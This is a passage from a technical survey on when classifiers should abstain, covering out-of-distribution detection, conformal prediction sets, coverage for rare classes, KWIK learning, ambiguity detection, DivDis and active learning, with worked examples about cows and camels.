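A third method uses features, the numbers that the network computes just before its class scores. The developer averages the features of each class in the training data, then measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest average. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, allows for how much each feature normally varies, so a difference of 2 units counts for more in a feature that usually varies by 0.1 than in one that usually varies by 5.

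Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested all of these in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Maximum probability and energy are calculated from the same features, so they can't recover a difference that the features lack.

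Larger networks have better features, but the problem remains. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate features of ImageNet pictures from features of unfamiliar pictures, using examples of both, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. Real detectors did worse, partly because they also use features that don't help separate the two groups. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the most useful features for detecting one collection of unfamiliar pictures were the wrong ones for another.

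Confidence was no better at identifying unfamiliar inputs. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, scores such as maximum probability and energy also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks trained on ImageNet. Similarly, a language network that judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90% of the examples from each of two other collections of text. However, one of those collections, SNLI, has the same task and labels, so the network may often have been right to accept its examples.

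### Unfamiliar or misclassified?

Li and colleagues argue that these methods measure the wrong thing. A developer wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a low maximum probability indicates uncertainty about which known class to choose, and a large distance indicates that the input's features are unusual. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their label is appropriate even though the pictures are familiar. When the researchers used the network's uncertainty to distinguish such pictures from unfamiliar ones, the AUC was only about 0.6.

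The criticism is persuasive if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs, but less so if the aim is to avoid errors, because a photograph that shows both a cow and a camel is a good one to abstain on, however familiar it is. A classifier may also get an unfamiliar input right. If it recognises a cow on a beach, flagging the photograph wastes somebody's time. Checks for uncertainty and unfamiliarity may also both miss an error, such as when the network confidently calls a camel on grass a cow.

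Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs can help, but only if they resemble the ones that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as a third class for everything else. It put bottles and cans in the third class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar pictures. This usually improved detection, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures from the familiar classes, which the network should have classified.

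A class missing from the training data raises the same difficulty. Bhavaraju and colleagues' classifier has no llama class, so it has to label a llama as some mixture of cow and camel. To detect such inputs, they average the probabilities the classifier gives to training examples of each known class, then flag a new input if its probabilities are unusually far from every average. They report that finding new classes and retraining on them raised accuracy by 27 to 69 percentage points. Comparing probabilities this way would easily flag a llama that gets 50% for each class, but it can't distinguish a llama that gets 99% for "camel" from a camel.

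### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones. Only 950 of its 50,900 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct.

The AUC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare the unfamiliar inputs are. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of the same width, this detector has an AUC of about 0.99. Raising its threshold until it flags only 0.1% of familiar inputs would make about 37% of its alarms correct, but it would catch only 58% of the unfamiliar inputs.

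Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention, as in Chow's rule. At the original threshold, a person has to check about 54 flagged inputs to find one unfamiliar input. If the classifier would have got half of the unfamiliar inputs right anyway, the person has to check about 107 to prevent one error on an unfamiliar input. That may be worthwhile for a scan that could show cancer, but probably not for photos in an album.

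### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not need accurate probabilities. It gives a set of classes instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the true class (called set coverage in this section). *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which starts from a trained network and calibration examples, which are labelled examples that the developer kept out of training.

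Suppose there are 999 calibration photographs and the target is 95%. The developer scores each photograph as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true class, so a high score means the network did badly. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as the threshold. In general, with n examples and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

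If the threshold turns out to be 0.9, the set for a new photograph includes every class with a probability of at least 10%. A photograph with 97% for "cow" and 3% for "camel" gets the set {cow}, and one with 60% and 40% gets {cow, camel}. A lower threshold can produce an empty set. With a threshold of 0.3, a class needs a probability of at least 70%, so the second photograph's set would be empty. The simplest rule for abstaining is to answer only when the set contains exactly one class.

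The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new photograph to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The score of the new photograph's true class is then equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 positions among all the scores. It falls in the first 950 positions 95% of the time, and the set then includes the true class. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, though a poor network produces larger sets.

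The 95% guarantee applies to all sets together, so single-class sets can be right less often. Suppose 500 of 1,000 photographs get the set {cow, camel}, which always contains the correct class, and the other 500 get a single class. All 50 errors that the guarantee allows could then fall among the second 500, so the classifier would be right on only 90% of the photographs it answers.

The guarantee also fails when the distribution changes. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) calibrated prediction sets on clean ImageNet pictures with a target coverage of 90%, then tested them on pictures with severely altered contrast. Coverage fell to 5.3%. About 76% of the pictures got an empty set, which would have led a classifier to abstain, but another 19% got a set that contained only wrong classes.

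### Average and class-by-class set coverage

Prediction sets that contain the correct label 95% of the time on average can still miss it very often for a rare class. If 5% of photographs show camels and the other 95% show cows, sets that always include "cow" and never include "camel" meet the target.

The developer can get a separate 95% guarantee for each class by calculating that class's threshold from its own calibration examples. This takes at least 19 examples per class. With 19, the threshold is the score at position 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the highest score. With 18, the position is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th score, so the developer has to include that class in every set to keep the guarantee. A 90% guarantee takes at least 9 examples per class, and a 99% guarantee takes at least 99.

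For a class that makes up one in 10,000 inputs, a developer needs about 267,000 random photographs for a 95% chance of finding 19 examples. The developer must then keep all 19 out of training, where they would also be useful. Even then, the threshold depends on the worst of the 19 scores, so one odd photograph can put the class into many sets.

Ding and colleagues measured the trade-off on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare. They aimed for an average set coverage of 90%.

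| Method | Average number of species in a set | Species with set coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold, adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

Most species had fewer than ten test photographs, so chance affects these counts, but it can't explain all 421. If every species had a true set coverage of 90%, chance would put at most about 205 of them at or below 50% on average.

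The adjusted method divides the probability of each species by its share of the training data. If a species makes up 0.01% of the data and has a 2% chance of being the one in a photograph, its probability is 200 times its share, so it is likely to enter the set. Ding and colleagues also tried a weighted mix of the single threshold and the separate ones. With 99% of the weight on the separate thresholds, the average set shrank from 780 species to 7.6. The guarantees of both methods hold only on average.

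In *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, Liu, Huang and Ong (2025) instead penalise common classes that the network ranks low. This removes those classes from some sets, so the threshold has to loosen to keep average coverage at its target, which brings in more rare classes. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, a refined form of the method reduced a measure of uneven coverage from 19.00% to 15.86%, so most of the unevenness remained.

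### Classes with no calibration examples

In Pl@ntNet-300K, the median species has only three examples outside the training data, and some have none. Octadion and colleagues tried to predict a threshold for such species from the weights in the network's last layer, which show, for example, whether a species has many close competitors. They learned how the weights relate to the thresholds of species with calibration examples, then applied a small part of the predicted correction to species without any.

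In a test of this method on 300 ImageNet classes with all their calibration examples deleted, set coverage for the worst class rose by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0), while the average set size stayed the same. Thresholds chosen with the test labels would have raised coverage by 14 points. Eight existing methods produced no clear improvement.

The network had trained on plenty of pictures of these 300 classes, so they were not truly rare. When the researchers altered the weights to resemble those of truly rare species, the gain disappeared. There was also no gain on iNaturalist-2018, which has 8,142 species. The researchers say that no procedure can guarantee set coverage for a class that has no calibration examples. A class that is missing from the network's list, like the llama, can't appear in any set.

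### Skin images from new clinics

The sets can also miss a class when the images come from a new place. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) calibrated several methods on one collection of skin images and tested them on images from elsewhere. With one medical network, an existing method's sets included the right diagnosis in 96.4% of all cases but only 77.0% of cases of actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous. This happened even though the sets contained an average of 5.95 of the seven possible diagnoses.

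Akhtar and Tanveer used separate validation images to find classes the system was likely to handle badly, and loosened the thresholds for those classes. This raised the figure for actinic keratosis to 97.0%, but the average set grew to 6.27 diagnoses and the system referred 20% of images to a person. On a second collection, taken with ordinary cameras instead of dermatoscopes, the average set contained 4.98 of the five possible diagnoses, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from it.

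Their system gives each image an unfamiliarity score, compares it with the scores of calibration images, and refers the image if it would rank among the most unfamiliar 5%. If the scoring method is fixed in advance, this limits false alarms on familiar images to 5%, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will catch unfamiliar ones. On the same ordinary photographs, the system referred 83% of images with one network and 0.9% with another, so how unfamiliar the images seemed depended mostly on the network and its score.

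### How abstaining can widen gaps between groups

Abstaining on the least confident answers usually raises average accuracy on the rest, but it can leave a minority group worse off. Suppose a network relies mainly on the background. For a cow on sand, the background points to "camel" and the animal to "cow", so the network is often unsure when it is right and confident when it is wrong. A threshold on confidence then removes many of its correct answers. The numbers might look like this:

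| Group | Photographs | Accuracy without abstaining | Photographs answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 95% | 850 | 99% |
| Cows on sand | 100 | 60% | 50 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 91.5% | 900 | 95.8% |

The average improves by about 4 points, but the gap between the groups grows from 35 points to 59. The classifier abstains on half of the cows on sand but only 6% of the other photographs. If the inputs were patients, the group with more abstentions would wait longer for answers and receive worse ones.

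In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets of images and text and found that accuracy on some groups fell as the classifier abstained more. When they first trained the networks with group DRO, so that the groups started with similar accuracy, abstaining helped every group. But group DRO requires group labels in the training data.

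### What no method can guarantee

Better scores would not remove every limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no algorithm that trains only on familiar data can be guaranteed to approach the best possible performance whatever unfamiliar inputs arrive later. Suppose some photographs of camels are so blurred that they could equally well show llamas, which the classifier was not trained on. The classifier should label these photographs as camels if no llamas ever arrive, but flag them if many do. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which policy to follow.

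Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that gives little assurance in practice, because an algorithm could satisfy the definition of learnability by flagging every image it hasn't seen before and waiting until it has seen them all.

The results are more encouraging when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, called non-uniform learnability. Roughly, under this definition the number of examples needed may depend on the problem, so a developer may be unable to know in advance how many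 are enough.

Conformal prediction has a similar limit. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains why a useful 95% guarantee for each individual photograph needs further assumptions. The calibration data almost never include the exact photograph in question. Without an assumption that similar photographs have similar labels, its true class could be anything, and the calibration data would look the same. A method that guaranteed 95% for every photograph would therefore have to include each class in its prediction sets at least 95% of the time, which would make the sets useless.

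Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a more hopeful result in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their learner gets labelled training examples and sees the new inputs, without labels, before classifying them. It abstains where rules that fit the training data disagree about the new inputs. Given enough examples of both kinds, it makes few errors on the new inputs and rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution, even if an adversary chose the new ones. This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, because this learner sees the new inputs in advance and has an easier task, since it may classify an unfamiliar input as long as the answer is right.

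The proof assumes that one of the rules the learner considers is correct for both the training examples and the new inputs. This assumption fails if a new photograph shows a llama and the only classes are "cow" and "camel". The proof also doesn't limit how often the learner abstains on inputs from a new distribution. If many of the new photographs showed camels on grass, the learner might abstain on all of those. If only one in 10,000 did, the learner could misclassify every one and still meet an average error limit of 1%.

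## How a classifier can keep several readings of a concept open

A learner that sees new inputs one at a time can still abstain when the rules that fit the labels so far disagree. It has to keep all of those rules instead of committing to one, and someone has to supply the correct label each time it abstains. Each of these labels eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with a finite set of rules eventually stops abstaining.

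### "Knows what it knows" learning

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a strict definition of this kind of learning, called KWIK. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, H. An opponent secretly picks one of them as the correct rule, then presents inputs in any order. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or outputs "don't know" and receives the label. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen level, δ, and keep the number of "don't know" outputs within a limit that doesn't depend on how long the run lasts.

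If H is finite and the labels contain no errors, a simple method satisfies the definition. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far, answers when they all agree, and outputs "don't know" when they don't. When hypotheses disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the label received after each "don't know" removes at least one. The learner therefore outputs "don't know" at most one time fewer than the number of hypotheses in H.

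All four rules for cows and camels fit the labels for cows on grass and camels on sand. If the next photograph shows a camel on grass, the background rule and the rule "cow if there is a cow or grass" give "cow", while the other two give "camel", so the learner requests its label. The label "camel" leaves the animal rule and the rule "cow only if there is a cow on grass". These disagree about a cow on sand, so the learner requests a label for one, and the label "cow" leaves only the animal rule, after which the learner needs no more labels.

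The limit doesn't depend on how often each kind of case occurs. If the first photograph of a camel on grass came after ten million ordinary ones, the learner would still request a label for it, which a bound on average error can't guarantee.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, so a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might output "don't know" 1,024 times. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner that keeps track of which assignments are still possible will output "don't know" at most 89 times.

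The limits for other sets of hypotheses vary enormously. In the table, ε is the largest error the learner may make in a numerical answer.

| What the learner has to work out | Limit on "don't know" outputs |
|---|---|
| One of a finite set of rules | number of rules − 1 |
| A weighted sum of d numbers, with unknown weights | d |
| The distance to an unknown point on a plane | 3 |
| The probability that a coin lands heads | (1/2ε²) × ln(2/δ) |
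| A weighted sum of d numbers, with random errors in the labels | grows roughly as d³/ε⁴ |
| Which of n features must all be present for a "yes" | can grow as fast as 2^(n/2) |

For the weighted sum without errors, suppose the learner has been given the outputs for two inputs, 3 for (1, 1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0, 0). It can subtract to find that (0, 1, 1) gives 2, whatever the weights are. The input (0, 0, 1) could still give any number, so the learner has to request its output. With random errors, even a simple estimate can take many observations. Estimating a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes up to 185 tosses.

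The last row shows how forbidding mistakes can increase the number of labels a learner needs. A learner that is allowed some mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure. Each wrong "no" reveals a "yes" input that lacks some features, so the learner can cross those features off its list of required ones. With 40 features, it makes at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner can't guess, and may need around a million labels. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between these extremes and gives a general but inefficient method that minimises "don't know" outputs for a given number of permitted mistakes.

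The definition also requires the correct rule to be in H. Suppose H contained only the background rule and "cow if there is a cow or grass". Both label a camel on grass as a cow, so the learner would answer "cow" without asking. Adding every possible rule to H wouldn't help. In the example with sixteen binary strings, the 256 rules that fit the eight labels give conflicting answers for every unlabelled string, so the learner would abstain on all eight strings. A KWIK learner needs a set of rules that includes the correct one but is still small enough to generalise from, and nobody knows how to choose such a set for photographs.

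### Ambiguity in the data and conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues describe a broader problem, which they call inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is to build a system that detects when its training data leave the class of an input undetermined, and requests a label from a person only when necessary. In the tank story, the classifier should detect that it has no pictures of Soviet tanks under cloudy skies and request a label for one. A KWIK learner would do so if H contained both a rule based on tank type and a rule based on brightness.

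A Bayesian classifier, which gives each hypothesis a probability instead of keeping or discarding it, could also give an uncertain prediction for such a picture. But it would need a variable for how much brightness matters, and Taylor and colleagues say that finding the right variables is the difficult part. They consider a 95% guarantee, such as conformal prediction gives, too weak where one error could be very harmful. KWIK learning offers the kind of guarantee they want, but efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. A later version allows for some cases in which no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

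The second problem Taylor and colleagues describe is how to learn a conservative concept, one that leaves out highly atypical cases. This matters most when another system searches for objects that the classifier will accept, as with the tiny screwdriver. The simplest concept of a screwdriver that fits the training examples may include tiny ones, while the narrowest includes only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training data, so the system could never make a new one. Taylor and colleagues want something in between, but acknowledge that it isn't clear what a reasonable choice would be.

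One suggestion is to accept only the cases that are unambiguously positive. With the four rules for cows and camels, these are initially just the cows on grass, so the concept excludes every cow on a beach until someone labels one. Agreement between the rules is also safe only if H contains the correct rule. Otherwise, a search could still select something like the tiny screwdriver, which every surviving rule accepts.

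The forum post *Ambiguity Detection* proposes building the caution into training by adding a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty grows with the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to any known class, and everything else counts as "unknown". The post presents no experiments, and that share is hard to measure because almost all possible images are meaningless noise. The penalty could also make the classifier label a few training examples "unknown" because covering them would take too much extra space. The post regards this as desirable, since more examples of the same kind would eventually force the classifier to include them, but the ten cows on sand could easily be among the examples left out.

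### Learning from positive examples alone

*Learning a concept using only positive examples*, another forum post, discards the negative examples. Its example is a machine that can assemble burritos atom by atom and has detailed scans of ordinary ones. A learner uses the scans to estimate a "natural" distribution, b, which gives the probability of each possible burrito. This step assumes unlimited computing power.

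The machine's own method of making burritos has a distribution too, f. The post measures how far f departs from nature in "bits of unnaturalness":

bits = log₂ of the largest value of f(x)/b(x) over all burritos x

Suppose the machine can make only one in 1,000 of the natural designs, and makes those in their natural proportions. Each is then 1,000 times as likely as in nature, so the method has about 10 bits of unnaturalness. If the burritos it could make had a total natural probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, perhaps because they all contained something strange, the method would have 100 bits.

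The guarantee follows directly from the definition. A method with k bits makes no burrito more than 2ᵏ times as likely as nature does, so for any kind of harm that is never negative,

average harm under f ≤ 2ᵏ × average harm under b

At 10 bits, the machine's burritos are on average at most about 1,000 times as harmful as natural ones. This limit is reassuring if natural burritos are almost harmless. The main attraction of the idea is that nobody has to list the possible harms in advance.

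However, the measure can't distinguish a dangerous novelty from a harmless one. If one natural burrito in a million has a particular fold, a machine that always folds burritos that way has about 20 bits of unnaturalness, and a limit of 10 bits would forbid it. The post concedes that every new method of making burritos will produce ones that were unlikely under older methods, so the system could end up unable to do anything. Raising the limit to 20 bits would allow the fold but weaken the guarantee from a factor of 1,000 to a million.

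The bits also add up across a sequence: a hundred independent burritos at 10 bits each total 1,000 bits, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on harm that depends on the whole sequence.

### Training classifiers to disagree

A developer can't list every rule a neural network could learn that fits the labels, but can train a few that differ in useful ways. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method for this, DivDis, with the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, where either the animal or the background could explain the labels. One network computes features from a photograph, and two or more "heads", small final layers, each use those features to predict a class. Every head has to fit the training labels. The developer also supplies unlabelled photographs from the place where the classifier will be used, and training pushes the heads to give unrelated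 answers on those.

DivDis minimises the mutual information between heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could use the same feature as another head and always give the opposite answer. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled photographs. Two heads that both go by the background have a mutual information of 0.69, and so do two heads that always give opposite answers. A head that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background have a mutual information of 0, because one answer gives no information about the other. No other pair of the four rules gets that low. A further penalty stops a head from giving the same answer for nearly every unlabelled photograph.

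The developer then has to choose a head. DivDis finds the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. For cows and camels, one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert could be enough. Even if the photographs are chosen at random, few labels are needed, because the choice is between heads rather than between all the settings of a network. By Lee and colleagues' bound, 36 random labels are enough to pick the better of two heads with 95% confidence if their error rates differ by 50 percentage points.

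To test the method, the researchers removed every exception from the training data of several benchmarks. In Waterbirds, all the training waterbirds were over water and all the landbirds over land. In CelebA, the task was to recognise a slightly open mouth, which always appeared with lipstick. In MultiNLI, the network classified how two sentences relate, and negative words such as "never" identified the contradictions. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group.

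| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

Group DRO was bound to do badly because it had no exceptions to give extra weight to. DivDis also had unlabelled pictures that the other methods lacked, so the comparison is not quite even. The labels used to choose between classifiers can't explain the gain by themselves. When Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary networks on Waterbirds and picked the better one in the same way, its accuracy on the worst group was only 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned much the same rule.

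Other results were weaker. On a CelebA task about wavy hair, DivDis scored 67.1% and group DRO scored 83.7%. On the usual version of CelebA, which includes exceptions, DivDis reached 55.0% on the worst group, while a rival method reached 81.1% when its developers could use group labels to tune it. Without group labels for tuning, the rival fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

The number of heads also matters. In one test, each input combined four small images, and the training labels matched all four. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the easiest kind of image but only 53.4% for the hardest, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who doesn't know how many readings the labels allow may therefore miss the intended one.

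DivDis depends heavily on its unlabelled photographs. If they show only cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal rule and the background rule agree on all of them. The heads can then lower their mutual information only by misclassifying familiar photographs, so training does not push them towards separate rules, and labelling any of these photographs would not show which rule is correct. If one in 10,000 of the unlabelled photographs showed a camel on grass, it would have little effect on training. Augmentation could add more such photographs, but only if the developer already suspected that the classifier might rely on the background.

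The result was similar for collapsed lungs, where DivDis raised the AUC slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737, for images without a chest drain. Lee and colleagues had chosen the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain and half did not, which required knowing that drains were the problem.

### Which readings are worth keeping

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains why unlabelled data matter. In his example, every training image shows either two stacked zeros or two stacked ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero or any of hundreds of other fragments would also be enough to classify the images. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, it matters whether the label refers to the top or the bottom digit. If they include digits whose left and right halves don't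 match, other questions matter.

This makes "ask only when necessary" more manageable, because the system can ignore ambiguities that never affect an input it receives. But the system may not detect an ambiguity until the edge case arrives.

Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI built a benchmark from images of faces. In the training images, smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have "sad". The system then has to classify images in which the word and the expression conflict, and produce several candidate interpretations of the labels. A person still has to decide whether the labels were meant to refer to the expression or the word.

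Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the wider task of extending a concept to a situation where its defining features no longer occur together. There may be one obvious extension, as when someone paints a car a new colour, or there may be several. For example, the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat, and neither is the only correct successor.

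Armstrong is fairly hopeful about the smiling-face problem, on which Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed. A system that learned from videos of happy people might conclude that the goal is to make more such videos, and Armstrong agrees that this reading fits the data best. He believes that the intended reading, about the people themselves, would rank close behind for a system with a good model of the world, though he says he has not proved this. Even if he is right, the correct reading would only be one of the candidates, and something other than the original labels would have to select it.

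### Can easy cases settle all the others?

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a forum post, argues against the more ambitious hope that an algorithm could answer "yes" only when that is correct and always handle at least one case beyond its training data. The algorithm would learn from easy questions that people can answer, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. Someone could add each new case to the data and rerun the algorithm until it could answer every question, including those that depend on what people value. But the original data contained only answers to factual questions. The author finds it hard to see where the information about values could have come from and suspects that no such algorithm can exist, but concedes that this is not a formal proof.

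Relying on repetition is a weak point, because the classifier can improve every round and still never learn some cases. A commenter gives the example of a classifier for articles below a certain length. If it learns in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an article, it can handle new cases forever without learning to classify a long article that has no such spaces. The author accepts this and suggests a stronger premise, that each round must solve some percentage of the remaining cases. At 10% a round, about 0.5% would remain after 50 rounds, but it is much harder to believe that an algorithm could do this.

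Near-certainty isn't enough for the repetition either. If each new answer has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 in a row are all right is only 37%. The author suggests accepting only answers on which several systems agree, perhaps with different sensors. This helps if their errors are independent, but if they all fail on the same 1% of cases, the answers they agree on are still right only 99% of the time.

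The commenter also gives a shorter argument, which doesn't depend on repetition, that extrapolation can't create information. Two worlds could have identical labels for the easy cases but different correct answers for some harder case, so a classifier that must never be wrong has to abstain on the harder case. The author replies that the same reasoning would make all statistical learning impossible. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs could always have had some other distinction in mind, yet classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs.

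Both points hold in the cows and camels example. The labels could refer to the animal or to the background, and the training labels would be the same either way, so no classifier can guarantee the right answer for a camel on grass. A classifier biased towards animals will still answer correctly if the labels refer to the animal, and if that is much more likely, the bias is a good one. The reply therefore defends ordinary learning, which relies on such biases and aims only for a low average error, but it doesn't show that a classifier can be guaranteed never to be wrong.

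KWIK learning does make that promise, and it gets the missing information from the assumption that the correct rule is in H and from the labels it requests. Labels that a classifier generates itself can't replace these sources. As another commenter points out, a learner that has already drawn every justified conclusion from its data learns nothing from its own predictions. The author agrees, but notes that repeated rounds of self-labelling could still help a learner work out what its original labels imply. The post leaves open how much those original labels imply about unfamiliar cases.

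The post's example of a mirrored dog suggests that the answer varies from concept to concept. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would look healthy but starve, because its body could not use ordinary food. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm that its owner cared about. Labels for ordinary healthy dogs and ordinary diamonds don't reveal this difference. But a system that knew enough chemistry could predict that the dog would starve, and a person told this could easily say whether it mattered.

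Another commenter questions whether a concept needs to cover every case. A system that plans how to protect a diamond can choose a plan that leaves it in the vault, so it never has to decide whether a diamond that someone took apart and rebuilt is still the same one. This works for a system that can choose its situations, but a wildlife classifier has to handle any animal that passes the camera. If its surviving rules disagree about an animal, it needs someone to provide a label.

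## How interactive learning finds the missing labels

A learner with many unlabelled photographs can search them for ones on which its surviving rules disagree and ask a person to label those. This is active learning, in which the learner chooses which inputs people label. Interactive learning is the wider term for any training in which people and the learner exchange questions, labels or corrections over several rounds. It also includes schemes in which people look for the classifier's mistakes.

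### Halving the hypotheses

Suppose a developer lines up 1,023 photographs from darkest to brightest, and the correct label changes from "night" to "day" somewhere along the line. There are 1,024 possible places for the change, counting both ends. The learner queries the label of the middle photograph. If the label is "day", the change comes before it, and if it is "night", the change comes after it, so 512 places remain either way. The next queries leave 256 places, then 128, and after ten queries only one place is left, which determines all 1,023 labels.

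Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, uses a threshold like this to compare active learning with ordinary training. To get the error rate below ε, a learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε if the examples are picked at random, but only to the logarithm of 1/ε if it chooses which examples to label. Lowering the target from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes 100 times as many labels with random examples, but only about seven more with chosen ones. Active learning reduces only the labelling, since both learners need about the same number of photographs.

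The same arithmetic works for any finite set of hypotheses, as long as the learner can always find an input that splits the remaining ones about evenly. A million hypotheses then take about 20 labels, and a trillion take about 40. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta proved that always choosing the input that gives the most even split is approximately as good as any other strategy. But sometimes no input gives a nearly even split, and then even the best strategy needs many labels.

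### One question for each rival

Suppose the learner favours the animal rule but has to eliminate 1,024 rivals, each of which differs from it on a single photograph. For example, one rival labels a particular camel on grass a cow, and another labels a particular cow in snow a camel. If the animal rule is correct, every answer matches its prediction and eliminates only the rival that predicted otherwise. Eliminating them all takes 1,024 questions instead of ten.

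A learner that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis can't avoid this, because for any program there are others that behave the same way with one exception. It could dismiss those programs because a rule with an exception takes longer to describe. That may often be reasonable, but if the true concept has an exception, the learner will never request a label for it.

Dasgupta's lower bound covers the same situation. In his example, the inputs lie on a circle, and the favoured rule labels all of them positive. Each rival rule labels one slice negative, where each slice contains a fraction ε of the inputs and no two slices overlap. If ε is 0.1%, there are 1,000 rivals, and no strategy can reliably tell the rules apart with many fewer than 1,000 labels, however many unlabelled inputs it has. He pictures the rules as a star with the favoured one at the centre and a rival on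 each spoke, so that each question removes one spoke.

He also gives a general measure of difficulty. The learner still has to choose between any two hypotheses that disagree on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A question is useful if it eliminates at least a fraction ρ of these pairs whatever the answer, and τ is the share of inputs that make useful questions. Roughly, the number of labels needed grows with 1/ρ and the number of unlabelled inputs with 1/τ. For the night and day photographs ρ is a half, and for the star it is about ε. A rare photograph can be an excellent question, but if only one in 10,000 is useful, the learner has to go through about 10,000 to find it.

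Rare classes are difficult for a related reason. Suppose a million photographs are in a line and 100 neighbouring ones belong to a rare class. A learner that asks about photographs at random needs about 10,000 questions on average to find one of the 100. It can then find where the class begins and ends with two searches of at most 20 questions each. A person who can supply the first example therefore saves the learner nearly all the questions.

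The lower bound counts the labels needed to verify that a classifier is correct, which can be more than the number needed to find it. If a learner starts with the animal rule and that rule is correct, it has the right classifier before it receives any labels. Theorists have since shown that active learning eventually beats random labelling on nearly every problem, provided the learner doesn't have to verify that its classifier is correct. This result helps less with edge cases, because the developer wants to know whether any exceptions remain undiscovered.

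Broader questions can also get around the star. The learner could ask whether the animal rule is right about all 1,024 disputed photographs. A "yes" would settle it, and after a "no", the learner could find the exception with ten more questions about smaller and smaller groups. But somebody would have to look at all 1,024 photographs to answer the first question, so this saves effort only if people can judge a whole group together. A zoologist might do that for "camels on grass", but not for a random assortment.

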